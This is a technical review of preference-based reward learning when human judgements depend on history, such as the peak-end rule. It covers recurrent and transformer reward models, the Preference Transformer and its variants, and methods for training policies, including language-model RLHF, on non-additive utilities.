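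A person's standards can also shift from one question to the next. In *Active Learning of Reward Dynamics from Hierarchical Queries*, Basu, Bıyık and colleagues (2019) imagine someone choosing how their car should behave when another driver cuts in. The person first chooses to slow down, but finds this frustrating and next time prefers to block the other car. A model with one fixed reward function would treat this change in preference as noise. Basu and colleagues instead assume that the person is in one of two modes, such as cooperative or competitive, each with its own linear reward function.

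The method learns these modes from a chain of questions. The person watches an opening scene, chooses between two continuations, and then chooses between two continuations of the one they picked. The mode stays fixed during each choice but can change between choices, with probabilities that depend on what the person has just seen. The method recovered both reward functions when simulated users had two modes. It does not model how an early moment affects the judgement of a later one within the same clip.

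For tasks with strict rules about order, the memory can be expressed in logic. In *Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks*, Shah, Wadhwania and Shah (2020) infer a logical description of a task from a teacher's demonstrations and judgments of the robot's attempts. In their user study, the robot performed the task without errors for every participant. *RLAF* (2025) uses a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed list of states and rules for moving between them. Two states, "no key" and "key", would be enough for the treasure task. The automaton ranks the trajectory segments used to learn the reward function, so the method needs no human judge, but someone has to know the relevant rules beforehand.

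### Learning what to remember

Early and colleagues learn both δ and r from data, so the designer does not have to specify what the memory contains. An alternative is to treat the whole history as the state, which loses no information but quickly becomes unmanageable. With only ten combinations of state and action, there are 10²⁰ possible histories of 20 steps. Kausik, Mutti and colleagues (2024), in *A Theoretical Framework for Partially-Observed Reward States in RLHF*, analyse a more general model in which the judge's internal state can also change at random. They prove that a learner can exploit the structure of the problem to avoid the exponential growth in difficulty, as episodes get longer, that comes from treating each history as a separate state.

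Early and colleagues recognised their learning problem as multiple-instance learning, in which a "bag" of items has a label but the individual items do not. For example, a pathologist may mark a tissue slide as cancerous without marking which patches contain the cancer, and the model has to learn what each patch contributes. Here the bag is a trajectory, its items are the steps, and its label is the return, meaning the trajectory's total reward. Training minimises the squared difference between the true and predicted returns, and uses no rewards for individual steps.

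Like the additive model, the simplest multiple-instance methods assume that the items are independent and their order is irrelevant. Newer methods use transformers or graph networks to let items affect one another. Early and colleagues preferred a recurrent network because it carries a hidden state forward from step to step, as their equations do. They used a long short-term memory (LSTM) network, in which learned gates control how much of the old state to keep and how much new information to add.

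Each of the four networks compared has one part that turns a step into a list of features and another that turns its input into a prediction.

The **additive network** sums separate step scores, as in the 2017 method, and serves as the baseline.

The **whole-trajectory network**, an existing design, uses an LSTM to read all the steps and predicts the return from the final hidden state. It doesn't produce a reward for each step, so Early and colleagues reconstruct these rewards afterwards by computing the network's predicted return after each step and taking the differences between consecutive predictions. But the network is trained only on complete trajectories, so its predictions for unfinished ones may be poor.

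The **step-reward network** outputs a reward from the hidden state at every step and sums these rewards to predict the return. Training therefore adjusts the step rewards to correct any error in the predicted return. However, the hidden state has to contain everything relevant to the reward, including the agent's current position.

The **skip-connection network** also passes the current step's features directly to the part that predicts the reward, so the hidden state doesn't have to carry them. In the key task, the hidden state then only needs to record whether the agent has the key, because the skip connection provides the agent's position.

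Preliminary tests on artificial sequences checked that memory made the difference. Each item contained a value that counted only while a switch was on. The additive network worked when each item also showed the switch's position, but failed when it showed only whether somebody had just pressed the switch, because the position then depended on all the earlier presses.

### Results on five tasks

The main experiments used five tasks, four of them in the same square with the same recorded state, the agent's position:

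- **Timer:** the treasure costs one point per step for the first 50 steps and earns one point per step after that.
- **Moving:** the treasure zone slides from side to side.
- **Key:** the key-and-treasure task above.
- **Charger:** the treasure pays more the longer the agent has spent in a charging zone, up to a limit.
- **Lunar Lander:** a simulated spacecraft has to spend 50 steps on a landing pad, then take off and hover.

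For each task in the square, Early and colleagues generated 5,000 trajectories of 100 random actions, selected to cover a wide range of outcomes. In the key task, half reached the treasure with the key, a quarter found only the key, and a quarter never found the key. A program labelled each trajectory with its exact return.

The table shows the mean squared errors on trajectories held back from training. The Lunar Lander returns are divided by 100, and its step errors are in units of 0.00001.

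| Network | Timer | Moving | Key | Charger | Lunar Lander |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Error in the return* | | | | | |
| Additive | 130.8 | 22.2 | 7.76 | 7.78 | 2.30 |
| Whole-trajectory | 3.15 | 13.0 | 0.36 | 0.69 | 0.42 |
| Step-reward | 7.31 | 11.1 | 0.49 | 0.63 | 1.22 |
| Skip-connection | 0.61 | 5.31 | 0.39 | 0.13 | 0.50 |
| *Error in the step rewards* | | | | | |
| Additive | 0.217 | 0.068 | 0.011 | 0.025 | 7.48 |
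| Whole-trajectory | 101.8 | 3.03 | 0.010 | 0.037 | 120.2 |
| Step-reward | 0.263 | 0.069 | 0.002 | 0.005 | 9.34 |
| Skip-connection | 0.073 | 0.026 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 7.37 |

All three networks with a memory predicted returns much better than the additive one. In the timer task, where returns can range from −50 to 50, the additive network was typically off by about 11 points and the skip-connection network by less than one. In the key task, their typical errors were about 2.8 and 0.6 points.

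The agent trains on the step rewards, which were harder to recover. The whole-trajectory network predicted returns best in two of the tasks, but its step rewards for the timer task were typically off by about ten, when the true values were all −1, 0 or 1. In the timer and moving tasks, the step-reward network predicted returns far better than the additive network but was no better at recovering step rewards. Only the skip-connection network had a lower step-reward error than the additive network in all five tasks, and for Lunar Lander the difference was much smaller than the uncertainty in the averages.

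On Lunar Lander, many training runs got stuck at a return error of around 2.1, so the table averages the best five of ten runs. Early and colleagues also designed the networks to favour positive step rewards, because they knew that the true ones were never negative. They took the trajectories from agents trained on the true reward, which would not be available in a real application.

The experiments used a hidden state of two numbers, which was known to be enough for every task. With a real judge, nobody would know in advance how many numbers the memory needs. The small hidden state could be plotted to show what the skip-connection network had stored. In the key task, states with and without the key formed separate groups. In the timer task, the states lay along a curve in order of time.

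Early and colleagues then trained agents on the rewards from the three recurrent networks, giving each agent its network's hidden state as an extra input. They scored the agents with the true reward function. Agents trained with the skip-connection network did best. Overall, they came closest to agents that had the true reward and the true hidden state, and they outperformed those agents in the timer task and Lunar Lander. Agents trained on the true reward without the hidden state did poorly.

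In Lunar Lander, all three networks produced agents that learned to land, but only the skip-connection network's agents reliably learned to hover, earning around 200 points for it while the others earned almost none. Yet the step-reward network's average step error was only about a quarter higher than the skip-connection network's. Early and colleagues suggest that the skip-connection network's hidden state was easier for the agent to use than the true one, and that some errors in its rewards may have guided the agent towards the goal. If so, an agent's success doesn't reliably measure how accurately a model has captured the judge's utility. The comparison also doesn't include agents trained on the additive network's rewards.

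### From a program's scores to people's choices

The labels in these experiments were more informative than people's choices usually are. A return of 3 gives the value of the key-first clip, while a comparison would only show that this clip is better than the other. People also struggle to give consistent scores. *Reward Learning with Trees* (Bewley, Lawry and colleagues, 2022) cites experiments in which relative judgements were easier and less variable than absolute ones, partly because people did not have to keep a fixed scale in mind.

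In principle, the hidden-state utility can be used directly in the Bradley-Terry formula to learn from comparisons instead of scores, and later researchers did fit recurrent models to human comparisons. But Kausik and colleagues prove that simply replacing scores with comparisons in a method designed for scores fails when the learner keeps choosing new behaviour to show the judge. They had to change how the method works internally.

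Early and colleagues say that human labels would differ from theirs in form, be fewer in number, and contain errors. They tested only the effect of errors, by swapping the returns of some trajectories in the four tasks set in the square. In every comparison except the one for step rewards in the timer task, at least 30% of the labels had to be swapped before the skip-connection network did as badly as the additive network did with perfect labels.

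This is encouraging if people's errors are random, like the swaps. But a judge who always forgets the beginning of a clip makes a consistent error, which a network with a memory could learn as part of the task.

Early and colleagues chose tasks in which the reward depended on information missing from the recorded state, so the additive network was bound to fail. Their results show that a recurrent network can recover such a dependence when it exists and the labels are good enough. Because no person judged any of the trajectories, the experiments do not show whether human judgements contain such a dependence.

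In Basu and colleagues' driving study, the method found two modes in simulated users who had two. With ten real people, however, the two learned reward functions were nearly the same for each person, giving average rewards that differed by only 6% to 12%. The participants' ratings also showed no significant dependence on mode. The researchers suggest that safe, legal driving leaves little room for two different sets of preferences, and that their simulator may not have been realistic enough to make anyone angry.

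## How does the Preference Transformer weigh some moments more than others?

A recurrent network lets earlier events affect later rewards, but it still gives every reward the same weight in the sum. *Preference Transformer* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2023) makes rewards depend on history and also gives each moment its own weight. Like Early and colleagues, Kim and Park's team expected early events in a clip to affect how labellers see later ones. They also argued that people are very sensitive to remarkable moments, citing Kahneman's work and an eye-tracking study of video game players. The players took longer and moved their eyes more in situations that could bring a large reward or penalty. They were deciding what to do next rather than judging a recording, so the study is indirect evidence about labellers.

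For a clip of H steps, the utility is a weighted sum:

U = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w_H r_H

The reward rₜ depends on everything in the clip up to step t, while the weight wₜ also depends on what happens afterward. A robot's stumble could therefore get a low weight if the robot recovers and a high one if it falls.

### Two kinds of attention

A transformer is a neural network built around attention, an operation that lets each item in a sequence use information from the others. The network computes a query, a key and a value for every item. It compares an item's query with each key to get a match score. It then takes the exponential of each score and divides it by the sum of the exponentials, as the Bradley-Terry formula does for two clips, which gives positive shares that add up to one. The item's output is the average of the values, weighted by these shares.

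The first part of the model is a causal transformer. It takes in the states and actions of the clip, each tagged with its step number. "Causal" means that it processes each state or action using only that item and earlier ones. For each step t, it outputs a list of features, xₜ, that summarises the clip so far. These features serve the same purpose as the hidden state in a recurrent network, but a transformer can draw directly on an event 80 steps back, while a recurrent network has to carry the information through 80 updates. Kim and colleagues used such features to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do double backflips, a task in which the reward has to depend on how many times the robot has already turned over.

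The second part, the preference attention layer, computes a query qₜ, a key kₜ and a value from each xₜ. Here the value is a single number, and it serves as the reward rₜ. Since xₜ contains nothing about later steps, neither does the reward. But the attention in this layer works in both directions, so each query is compared with the keys of all the steps, including later ones. The share that step i gives to step t is

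a(i, t) = exp(qᵢ · kₜ) / [exp(qᵢ · k₁) + … + exp(qᵢ · k_H)]

and the output for step i is

zᵢ = a(i, 1) r₁ + a(i, 2) r₂ + … + a(i, H) r_H

The clip's score is the average of these outputs. Collecting the terms for each reward gives the weighted sum above, with

wₜ = [a(1, t) + a(2, t) + … + a(H, t)] / H

A step's weight is the average share it receives from all the steps in the clip. The table shows an example with three steps.

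| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 1 | 0 | 4 | |
| Shares given by step 1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 2.7 |
| Shares given by step 2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 3.0 |
| Shares given by step 3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 3.3 |
| Average | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 3.0 |

The scores of two clips go into the Bradley-Terry formula, and the usual cross-entropy loss adjusts both parts of the network together. The labels don't mark the important moments, so the network learns its weights only from how well they help predict choices. In a maze task, the weights rose when a four-legged robot turned towards the goal or flipped over, though these peaks may not match what the labellers attended to.

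### A weighted average instead of a total

Each step's shares add up to one, so the weights do too. The score is therefore a weighted average of the rewards and lies between the lowest and highest reward. If every step has a reward of 2, the score is 2 whatever the weights are.

Unlike the additive model, the weighted average does not change a clip's score just because the clip is longer. Suppose one clip has six steps worth 2 each and another has three. The additive model scores them 12 and 6, so the judge should almost always pick the longer clip. The weighted average scores both clips 2, so the judge should pick each half the time. Extra steps can raise this score only if they have higher rewards than the rest, or if they change the weights or rewards of other steps. This is close to the duration neglect that psychologists found when people rated painful episodes, but it fits less well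 with Ariely and Loewenstein's finding that people give duration more weight when they choose between two sounds.

Kim and colleagues could not test the assumption, because all their clips were 100 steps long, or about three seconds of video. They describe their model as a generalisation of the additive one. The two would be the same if each reward depended only on the current state and action and every weight were 1. In their network, however, the weights cannot all be 1. The closest it can come is weighting every step by 1/100, which makes the score the average reward, a hundredth of the total. This doesn't affect the predictions when clips are equally long, since the network can learn rewards that are 100 times larger. If the clips differed in length, no single factor would turn the averages back into totals.

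A weighted average can also represent the peak-end rule, by putting half the weight on the most intense step and half on the last one. For the earlier clip with scores of 5, 0 and 0, this gives 2.5. But a plain sum of history-dependent rewards can give the same result, as it did when the second step of that clip received a penalty of 2.5. So in principle, the weights don't let the model represent any new rules for clips of a fixed length, but they may make it easier to learn rules in which a few moments decide the outcome.

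### The policy trains without the weights

Kim and colleagues trained most of their agents on fixed datasets of recorded behaviour. To assign a reward to a step, they fed the 100 steps ending at that step into the fitted network and took the value r for the last one. They did not use the weights. A step's weight depends on the clip, and a step in the middle of a long recording appears in 100 different 100-step clips, so it has no single weight.

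As a result, the policy can have a different goal from the one that explained the labels. Compare the uneven clip from the table above with a steady one:

| | Rewards | Weights | Score in the preference model | Total reward for the policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uneven clip | 1, 0, 4 | 0.2, 0.1, 0.7 | 3.0 | 5 |
| Steady clip | 2, 2, 2 | any | 2.0 | 6 |

The preference model predicts a 73% chance that the judge will choose the uneven clip. But a policy that maximises the sum of the step rewards would choose the steady behaviour, because its rewards add up to 6 instead of 5.

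The labels do not determine the size of this gap. Suppose another network gave the uneven clip rewards of 0.6, 0 and 8.4, with a weight of one third each. The clip's score would still be 3.0 and the predicted choice would be the same, but its rewards would total 9, so the policy would be trained towards the uneven behaviour. Because the loss depends only on each reward multiplied by its weight, two networks can fit the labels equally well and train policies towards opposite behaviours.

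The weights can still help the policy indirectly by changing how the step rewards are fitted. Within a clip, a label pushes the reward of a step with a weight of 0.7 seven times as hard as that of a step with a weight of 0.1, instead of pushing all the step rewards equally. If the weights pick out the moments that decided the judge's choice, the rewards for those moments should become more accurate, which helps the policy. Kim and colleagues also suggest using the weights to choose more informative questions for the labeller and to adjust the updates in reinforcement learning, but leave both to future work.

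A smaller mismatch is in how much history the network receives. During fitting, the reward for the tenth step of a clip depends on only ten steps, but during policy training, nearly every reward depends on a full 100. The network receives nothing older than that. In a long version of the key-and-treasure task, the network would be unable to distinguish an agent that had picked up the key 150 steps ago from one that had never found it, unless something in the recent steps showed that it had the key.

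Other methods train the policy in a way that more closely matches how they learn from preference labels. When *PrefO2O* adapts to a new task, it gives each segment a single score and uses the score of the latest H steps as the reward for the current step. The policy is therefore trained on the same kind of score that was fitted to the labels. However, the segments overlap, so a single event keeps affecting the reward until it leaves the window. *PAWS* (2026) uses comparisons of segments to learn an advantage function, which measures how much better an action is than the average action in the same situation, and then updates the policy on whole segments. Every step in a segment counts equally in this update, which works less well when the segment mixes good and bad actions. *PAWS* proposes weighting the steps by attention as one extension.

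### Importance from other sources

Verma and Metcalf (2024), in *Hindsight PRIORs for Reward Learning from Human Preferences*, build importance into the step rewards themselves, so that it affects the policy. They estimate importance with a world model, a transformer that learns from the agent's experience to predict the next state. They use the attention this model gives each earlier step as that step's importance. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, for example, the important steps are those in which the character lines up to leap from a platform.

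The clip's utility is still the plain sum of its step rewards. To fit them, Verma and Metcalf add a second term to the loss:

loss = cross-entropy + λ × average of (rₜ − αₜG)²

Here αₜ is the importance of step t, G is the clip's total predicted reward, and λ sets the strength of the second term. If the total is 5 and the importances are 0.2, 0.1 and 0.7, the targets for the three rewards are 1, 0.5 and 3.5. The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes this method as replacing the weights in Kim and colleagues' formula with the world model's attention. That replacement would leave the importances out of policy training, which is the problem the second term avoids.

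The method assumes that judges attend to the moments that best predict what happens next. Verma and Metcalf base this on research showing that people attend selectively when they evaluate behaviour, but the moments people attend to may not be the predictive ones. The world model learns without any preference labels, so it would assign each moment the same importance for a judge who cares about speed as for one who cares about smooth movement. Because each target has the same sign as the clip's total, the second term discourages the network from scoring one important moment as good and another in the same clip as bad.

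Gao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, take their weights from an expert's demonstration. They argue that the Preference Transformer's weights are hard to interpret because it learns them only from labels for whole clips. Their method finds the most similar step in the demonstration for each step of a clip and measures the distance dₜ between them. The weight is

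wₜ = exp(−dₜ/τ) / [exp(−d₁/τ) + … + exp(−d_H/τ)]

where τ controls how sharply the weights favour the closest matches. With τ = 0.7, the value that worked best, three steps at distances of 0, 1 and 2 get about 77%, 18% and 4% of the weight. These weights multiply ordinary step rewards that depend only on the current state and action. As in Kim and colleagues' model, they affect the policy only through the fitted rewards.

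Gao and colleagues also used their weights in Verma and Metcalf's type of loss, but their own weighted sum led to better agents in all three tasks they compared. They suspect that the extra term in Verma and Metcalf's type of loss conflicts with fitting the labels.

Their method assumes that judges base their choice on the moments that look most like expert behaviour. This makes sense when a clip stands out for getting something right, such as gripping a lid correctly, but less sense when it stands out for a failure. The method gives a fall little weight because it is unlike anything in a successful demonstration, while a judge who follows the peak-end rule would give it a lot.

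### States, actions and disagreeing judges

*PrefMMT* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) differs mainly in processing states and actions separately before combining them. One causal transformer finds patterns over time in the states, and another does the same for the actions. A further attention layer then adds information from the actions so far to each state, and from the states so far to each action. Averaging the two results gives one reward per step.

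*PrefMMT* scores a clip by adding up these rewards. Zhao and colleagues say the sum is not really equally weighted, because attention has already shaped every reward. But there are no separate weights to discard, so the policy trains on the same kind of reward that was used to fit the labels. To score the uneven clip at 3 and the steady one at 2, *PrefMMT* has to give them rewards that total 3 and 2. The drawback is that a moment's reward cannot depend on what happens later. If a fall makes an earlier burst of speed look reckless, the network has to subtract the difference from the reward at the moment of the fall.

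*PrefMMT* assumes that labellers care about how actions fit the situation. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a robot that should move a fragile object in a smooth arc but may move a sturdy one in a straight line. The Preference Transformer also receives both states and actions and could learn such a rule, but *PrefMMT* represents the relationship more directly. It is also unclear how much labellers know about the actions. A video shows the robot's movements but not the commands sent to its motors, and the force of its grip may be hard to judge by eye.

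*Decoding Global Preferences* (Zhu, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) extends the approach to teams of agents. It uses a chain of transformers to model dependencies over time and between teammates, so it can account for a judge who values one agent's move because of what a teammate was doing.

All these models fit a single standard of judgement to the labels, even if they come from many people. Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PrefMoE*, argue that this forces the model to average criteria that conflict. They keep the separate transformers for states and actions but replace the layer that combines them with four parallel versions, called experts. Each expert produces its own rewards for the clip. A small network called a router then gives each expert a share, and the shares add up to one:

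U = g₁U₁ + g₂U₂ + g₃U₃ + g₄U₄

Here Uₖ is the sum of expert k's step rewards, and gₖ is that expert's share. The policy's step rewards are mixed in the same way, with the shares set by the most recent H steps. An extra term in the loss penalises the router if the experts' average shares move away from a quarter each. Without this term, a single expert dominated within 1,000 passes through the training data. With only one expert, the model is the same as *PrefMMT*.

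Yuan and colleagues place the experts at the combining stage because they expect judges to agree on whether a task was completed but differ on subtler qualities, such as smoothness and efficiency. In one hopping-robot task, one expert seemed to specialise in a stable gait and another in forward progress.

However, the router's only input is the clip, so it has no information about who is judging. Suppose that 60 of 100 labellers prefer clip A to clip B because A is steadier, and the other 40 prefer B because it is faster. *PrefMoE* gives each clip one score, so it predicts the same probability for every labeller, and its best prediction is a 0.6 chance that a labeller prefers A. An additive model could make that prediction too. The experts can help if people apply different criteria to different kinds of clip, such as balance for slow movements and distance for fast ones. But the router sets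 the experts' shares for each clip separately, so the model can score A mostly on balance and B mostly on distance, even though a labeller comparing them may be applying one criterion to both.

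## How is a policy trained when the utility is not a sum of step rewards?

A fitted utility function ranks finished trajectories, but an agent has to choose its actions before the trajectory is finished. When the utility is a sum of step rewards, the agent can plan from the current state alone, because the rewards it has already collected add the same amount to every option. Standard algorithms use this property through the Bellman equation, which sets the value of a state equal to the next reward plus the value of the following state. They usually multiply the following state's value by a discount factor slightly below one, so that later rewards count for less.

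With a non-additive utility, the best action can depend on the past. Suppose a judge rates a trajectory by the average of its highest and last step scores. The agent has one choice left, between a certain score of 3.5 and a gamble that scores 0 or 6 with equal chance.

| Highest score so far | Utility of the sure option | Utility if the gamble scores 0 | Utility if the gamble scores 6 | Average utility of the gamble |
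|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.5 | 0 | 6 | 3 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 6 | 3.75 |

After a peak of 0, the sure option is better. After a peak of 3, the gamble is better, because the earlier peak raises the utility of a bad result. An agent that maximises the sum of the scores would take the sure option both times, because its score of 3.5 is higher than the gamble's average of 3. If the two histories are equally common, an agent that always takes the sure option gets an average utility of 3.5, one that always gambles gets 3.375, and one that remembers the peak can get 3.625.

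The best choice can depend on past scores even when outcomes are certain. Suppose the utility is the average of the highest score and the last score. Two steps remain, and the agent can score either 4 and then 1, or 0 and then 2. If its highest score so far is 0, the first option is better, with a utility of 2.5 rather than 2. If its highest score so far is 5, the second option is better, with a utility of 3.5 rather than 3, because the 4 no longer raises the peak.

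The Preference Transformer avoids part of this difficulty by dropping its importance weights when it trains the policy, but this can change what the policy is trained to maximize. Other methods try to train the policy on the same utility that explains the judge's choices.

### Giving the policy a memory

One remedy is to add the missing history to the state. In the gambling example, one extra number, the highest score so far, is enough. *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies* (Colaço Carr, Panangaden and Precup, 2024) proves a general condition for when a limited memory is sufficient. At each step, all the histories that leave the memory with the same contents must share a best action.

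The current state alone fails this test because the best action after a peak of 0 is different from the best action after a peak of 3. But the agent doesn't need to know the exact peak. The gamble is better when the peak is between 2 and 5, and the sure option is better when it is below 2 or above 5, so for this last choice the agent only needs to remember whether the peak is between 2 and 5.

Nägele, Olle and colleagues (2024) work out what the agent has to remember under various rules for combining step scores in *Tackling Decision Processes with Non-Cumulative Objectives using Reinforcement Learning*. To maximize the lowest score, the agent has to remember the lowest score so far, and to maximize the average, it has to remember the total and the number of steps. For the Sharpe ratio, a measure of investment performance that divides the average return by its standard deviation, it needs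 three numbers. Under some rules, the agent has to store every past score, so its state grows with the length of the trajectory.

These formulas require knowing both the step scores and the rule that combines them. With human labels, neither is known, so Early and colleagues use the hidden state of their recurrent network as the agent's memory. Since the fitted reward depends only on the hidden state and the current step, the agent has all the history it needs to maximise that reward. If the network has learned the judge's preferences incorrectly, however, the agent will be trained to maximise the wrong reward, and its memory will be suited to that reward.

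A designer who knows the rules of the task can get a stronger guarantee. *RLAF*, in which an automaton ranks the segments, includes a proof that the learned policy is within a small margin of the best one for the true non-Markovian goal. The proof assumes that the rankings are consistent, the reward function is flexible enough and the agent explores enough.

### Paying for changes in the verdict

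Most reinforcement learning algorithms also need a reward at every step. Nägele and colleagues pay the agent the change in utility since the previous step, the same device that let a hidden-state model represent the peak-end rule. For a trajectory with scores of 0, 0, 5 and 1, the payments are as follows:

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0 | 0 | 5 | 1 | |
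| Utility so far | 0 | 0 | 5 | 3 | |
| Payment | 0 | 0 | 5 | −2 | 3 |

The intermediate utilities cancel, so the rewards add up to the final utility. Nägele and colleagues prove that the expected total reward equals the expected utility for every policy, including in environments that involve chance. Any standard algorithm can therefore maximise the utility without modification. The agent still needs its memory, because the same score can give different rewards depending on the earlier scores. The final score of 1 gives a reward of −2 here, but would have given a reward of 1 if all the earlier scores had been 0.

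In one experiment, an agent had to land a simulated spacecraft without letting its top speed get too high. Agents trained on the change in top speed consistently found a better compromise than agents that were penalised for their squared speed at every step. In another experiment, an agent simplified diagrams of quantum processes. Its utility depended on the best diagram it had found at any point, so passing through worse diagrams did not lower its utility. It reached the best performance in about half as many training steps as an agent that maximised the sum of step rewards.

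The benefit did not always carry over to new data. Agents trading stock market indices scored 13.3 on the training years when trained on the exact Sharpe ratio and 10.5 when trained on a standard step-by-step approximation. On later years they had not seen, the two groups scored about the same (0.51 and 0.53). All these experiments used known scores and rules, so they test the training method, not whether anyone could learn the utility from comparisons.

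The terms no longer cancel when rewards are discounted. With a discount factor of 0.9, the rewards in the table are worth 0.81 × 5 − 0.729 × 2 = 2.59. A trajectory with scores of 0, 0, 0 and 3.5 has a higher utility (3.5 rather than 3), but its only reward comes at the last step and is worth 0.729 × 3.5 = 2.55. The agent would choose the trajectory that the judge likes less, because the early gain is discounted less than the later loss.

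For a trajectory of T steps with a discount factor of γ, the discounted payments add up to

γᵀ⁻¹U_T + (1 − γ)(U₁ + γU₂ + … + γᵀ⁻²U_{T−1})

where Uₜ is the utility after t steps and U₀ = 0. The second term rewards the agent for high utilities along the way, even if they don't last. One solution is not to discount. Another is to pay γUₜ − Uₜ₋₁ at each step, which leaves only γᵀU_T. This preserves the ranking of trajectories of equal length, but if lengths differ, it favours reaching a positive utility sooner.

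Rewarding an agent for changes in estimated utility also requires sensible estimates for unfinished trajectories. Early and colleagues' whole-trajectory network was trained only on complete trajectories and recovered the step rewards poorly. In Lunar Lander, agents trained on its rewards eventually earned all the points for staying on the landing pad, but took much longer than agents trained with the other networks.

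*Recursive Reward Aggregation* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) changes the Bellman equation and leaves the rewards and the state as they are. To maximise the highest reward, for example, it sets the value of a state to the larger of the next reward and the discounted value of the next state. The same approach covers averages, ranges, variances and other rules that can process one reward at a time. It works well when past rewards do not change which option is best. If nothing is random, for instance, an agent that maximises its highest remaining reward also maximises its highest reward overall. But a policy that observes only the current state cannot choose a safe option when its highest reward so far is 0 and a risky one when it is 3, however accurately the new equation evaluates that policy.

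### One score at the end

The simplest solution is to give the agent zero reward until the trajectory ends, and then give it the whole utility as the final reward. For scores of 0, 0, 5 and 1, the rewards are 0, 0, 0 and 3. This works for any utility function and doesn't require evaluating unfinished trajectories. Discounting does little harm, because it shrinks the utilities of equally long trajectories by the same factor. But the agent faces the full temporal credit assignment problem, because it gets one number for all its actions and has to find out by trial and error which of them mattered.

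Developers commonly train language models this way. They first collect people's choices between pairs of responses to the same prompt, then use them to fit a reward model, typically a language model modified to output a single number. They usually fit it with the Bradley-Terry formula, but each utility is now the score of a whole response instead of a sum over its words. The language model then writes new responses one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and receives the reward model's score after the last token. Developers usually add a small penalty for differing too much from the original model. In a response of 200 tokens, the first 199 receive no reward signal except this penalty.

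A score for the whole response can reflect order and context. For example, the reward model can give a low score to a response that answers correctly and then contradicts itself, even if each sentence would be fine elsewhere. The policy needs no extra memory, because its state is the prompt and all the text so far. It also starts out able to write fluent text, so some of its first responses are good. By contrast, a robot that starts with random movements may go through thousands of episodes without success, so a score at the end of each gives it little to learn from.

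The score usually covers only one response, but a conversation may continue for many turns. Colaço Carr and colleagues describe the whole conversation as the trajectory, with the language model's messages as actions and the user's messages as observations. Each new user message can depend on everything said before. A judge of whole conversations might prefer a response that asks for clarification, even if it is less useful by itself.

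End-of-episode scores also provide a way to use comparisons with existing algorithms. Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, design an interface between the judge and any algorithm that learns from one score per episode, as long as the algorithm tolerates small errors in the scores. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) The interface keeps a set of all the utility functions that fit the judge's answers so far. When the algorithm needs a score for a new trajectory, there are two possibilities:

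- If the functions in the set nearly agree on the score, the interface returns it without consulting the judge.
- If they disagree, the interface asks for repeated comparisons between the new trajectory and a fixed reference trajectory. If the new one wins 73% of the time, for example, the Bradley-Terry formula puts its utility one point above the reference. The interface then removes the functions that do not fit this answer.

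Wang and colleagues prove that the algorithm needs no more episodes than it would with scores from the true utility function. The number of questions depends on how complex the possible utility functions are and how accurate the scores must be, but not on the number of episodes.

The method relies on the judge's inconsistency. If the judge never made mistakes, the new trajectory would win every time or never, so the answers would show which trajectory was better but not by how much. Wang and colleagues prove that the best policy can then be impossible to identify. The same problem arises if nobody knows the formula that connects utilities to choices.

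*Towards Theoretical Understanding of Sequential Decision Making with Preference Feedback* (Drago, Mussi and Metelli, 2025) gives an example in which ranking the trajectories is not enough to determine the better policy. One policy produces the best of three trajectories half the time and the middle one half the time. Another produces the best one 80% of the time and the worst one 20% of the time. If the utilities are 4, 2 and 0, the second policy has the higher average utility, 3.2 to 3. If they are 4, 2 and −2, the first does, 3 to 2.8, even though the trajectories are ranked in the same order. A learner that maximizes average utility therefore has to know the size of the gaps between utilities, whether or not they are additive, and non-additive utilities make this problem no worse.

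### Training on comparisons directly

Some methods skip the reward model and fit the policy itself to the comparisons. One version, in *Fusing Rewards and Preferences in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), replaces the utility of a trajectory in the Bradley-Terry formula with the logarithm of the probability that the policy produces it:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α[log π(A) − log π(B)]))

Here π(A) is the probability of trajectory A under the policy, and α sets how strongly differences in probability affect the predicted preference. If α is 1 and the policy produces A about 2.7 times as often as B, the predicted probability that the judge prefers A is 0.73. Minimising the usual cross-entropy loss makes the chosen trajectories more likely and the rejected ones less likely.

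*Fusing Rewards and Preferences in Reinforcement Learning* assumes that the judge's utility U is a discounted sum of step rewards with a bonus for randomness. But the method would work for any utility if the policy could set the probability of every trajectory freely. The predicted preferences would then match the judge's when each trajectory's probability was proportional to exp(βU/α), where β measures how consistently the judge prefers the trajectory with higher utility.

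Real policies have less freedom because they choose one action at a time. The logarithm of a trajectory's probability is the sum of the logarithms of its action probabilities, plus terms for the environment that the policy does not control. If the policy observes only the current state, each action's term depends only on that state and action. The policy is then equivalent to an additive utility function whose step rewards are the log-probabilities of its actions. Removing the reward model therefore leaves the additive assumption in place unless the policy has a memory.

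Random outcomes cause another problem, because the action that wins most comparisons can have the lower average utility. Suppose one action leads to a utility of 100 with a probability of one in ten and to 0 otherwise, while another always leads to 5. The first has twice the average utility but loses about nine comparisons out of ten. A method that raises the probability of whichever action wins more often would therefore train the policy to avoid the first action. Some direct methods use regret in place of utility, which means they assume people judge trajectories by regret.

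Comparisons may also contradict one another so much that no utility function fits them, as when a judge usually prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. For such cases, Wang and colleagues look for a von Neumann winner, which is a policy whose trajectories the judge prefers at least half the time over those of any other policy. It may be a random mixture. If the three preferences are equally strong, for example, choosing A, B and C a third of the time each is a von Neumann winner. A von Neumann winner always exists, and Wang and colleagues find it by treating the problem as a game in which two policies compete for the judge's preference.

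### Models that score whole videos

Robotics researchers have started building large models that evaluate videos of many tasks. Because these models process many frames together, they can account for order and context. The difficulty is turning their evaluations into rewards for a policy.

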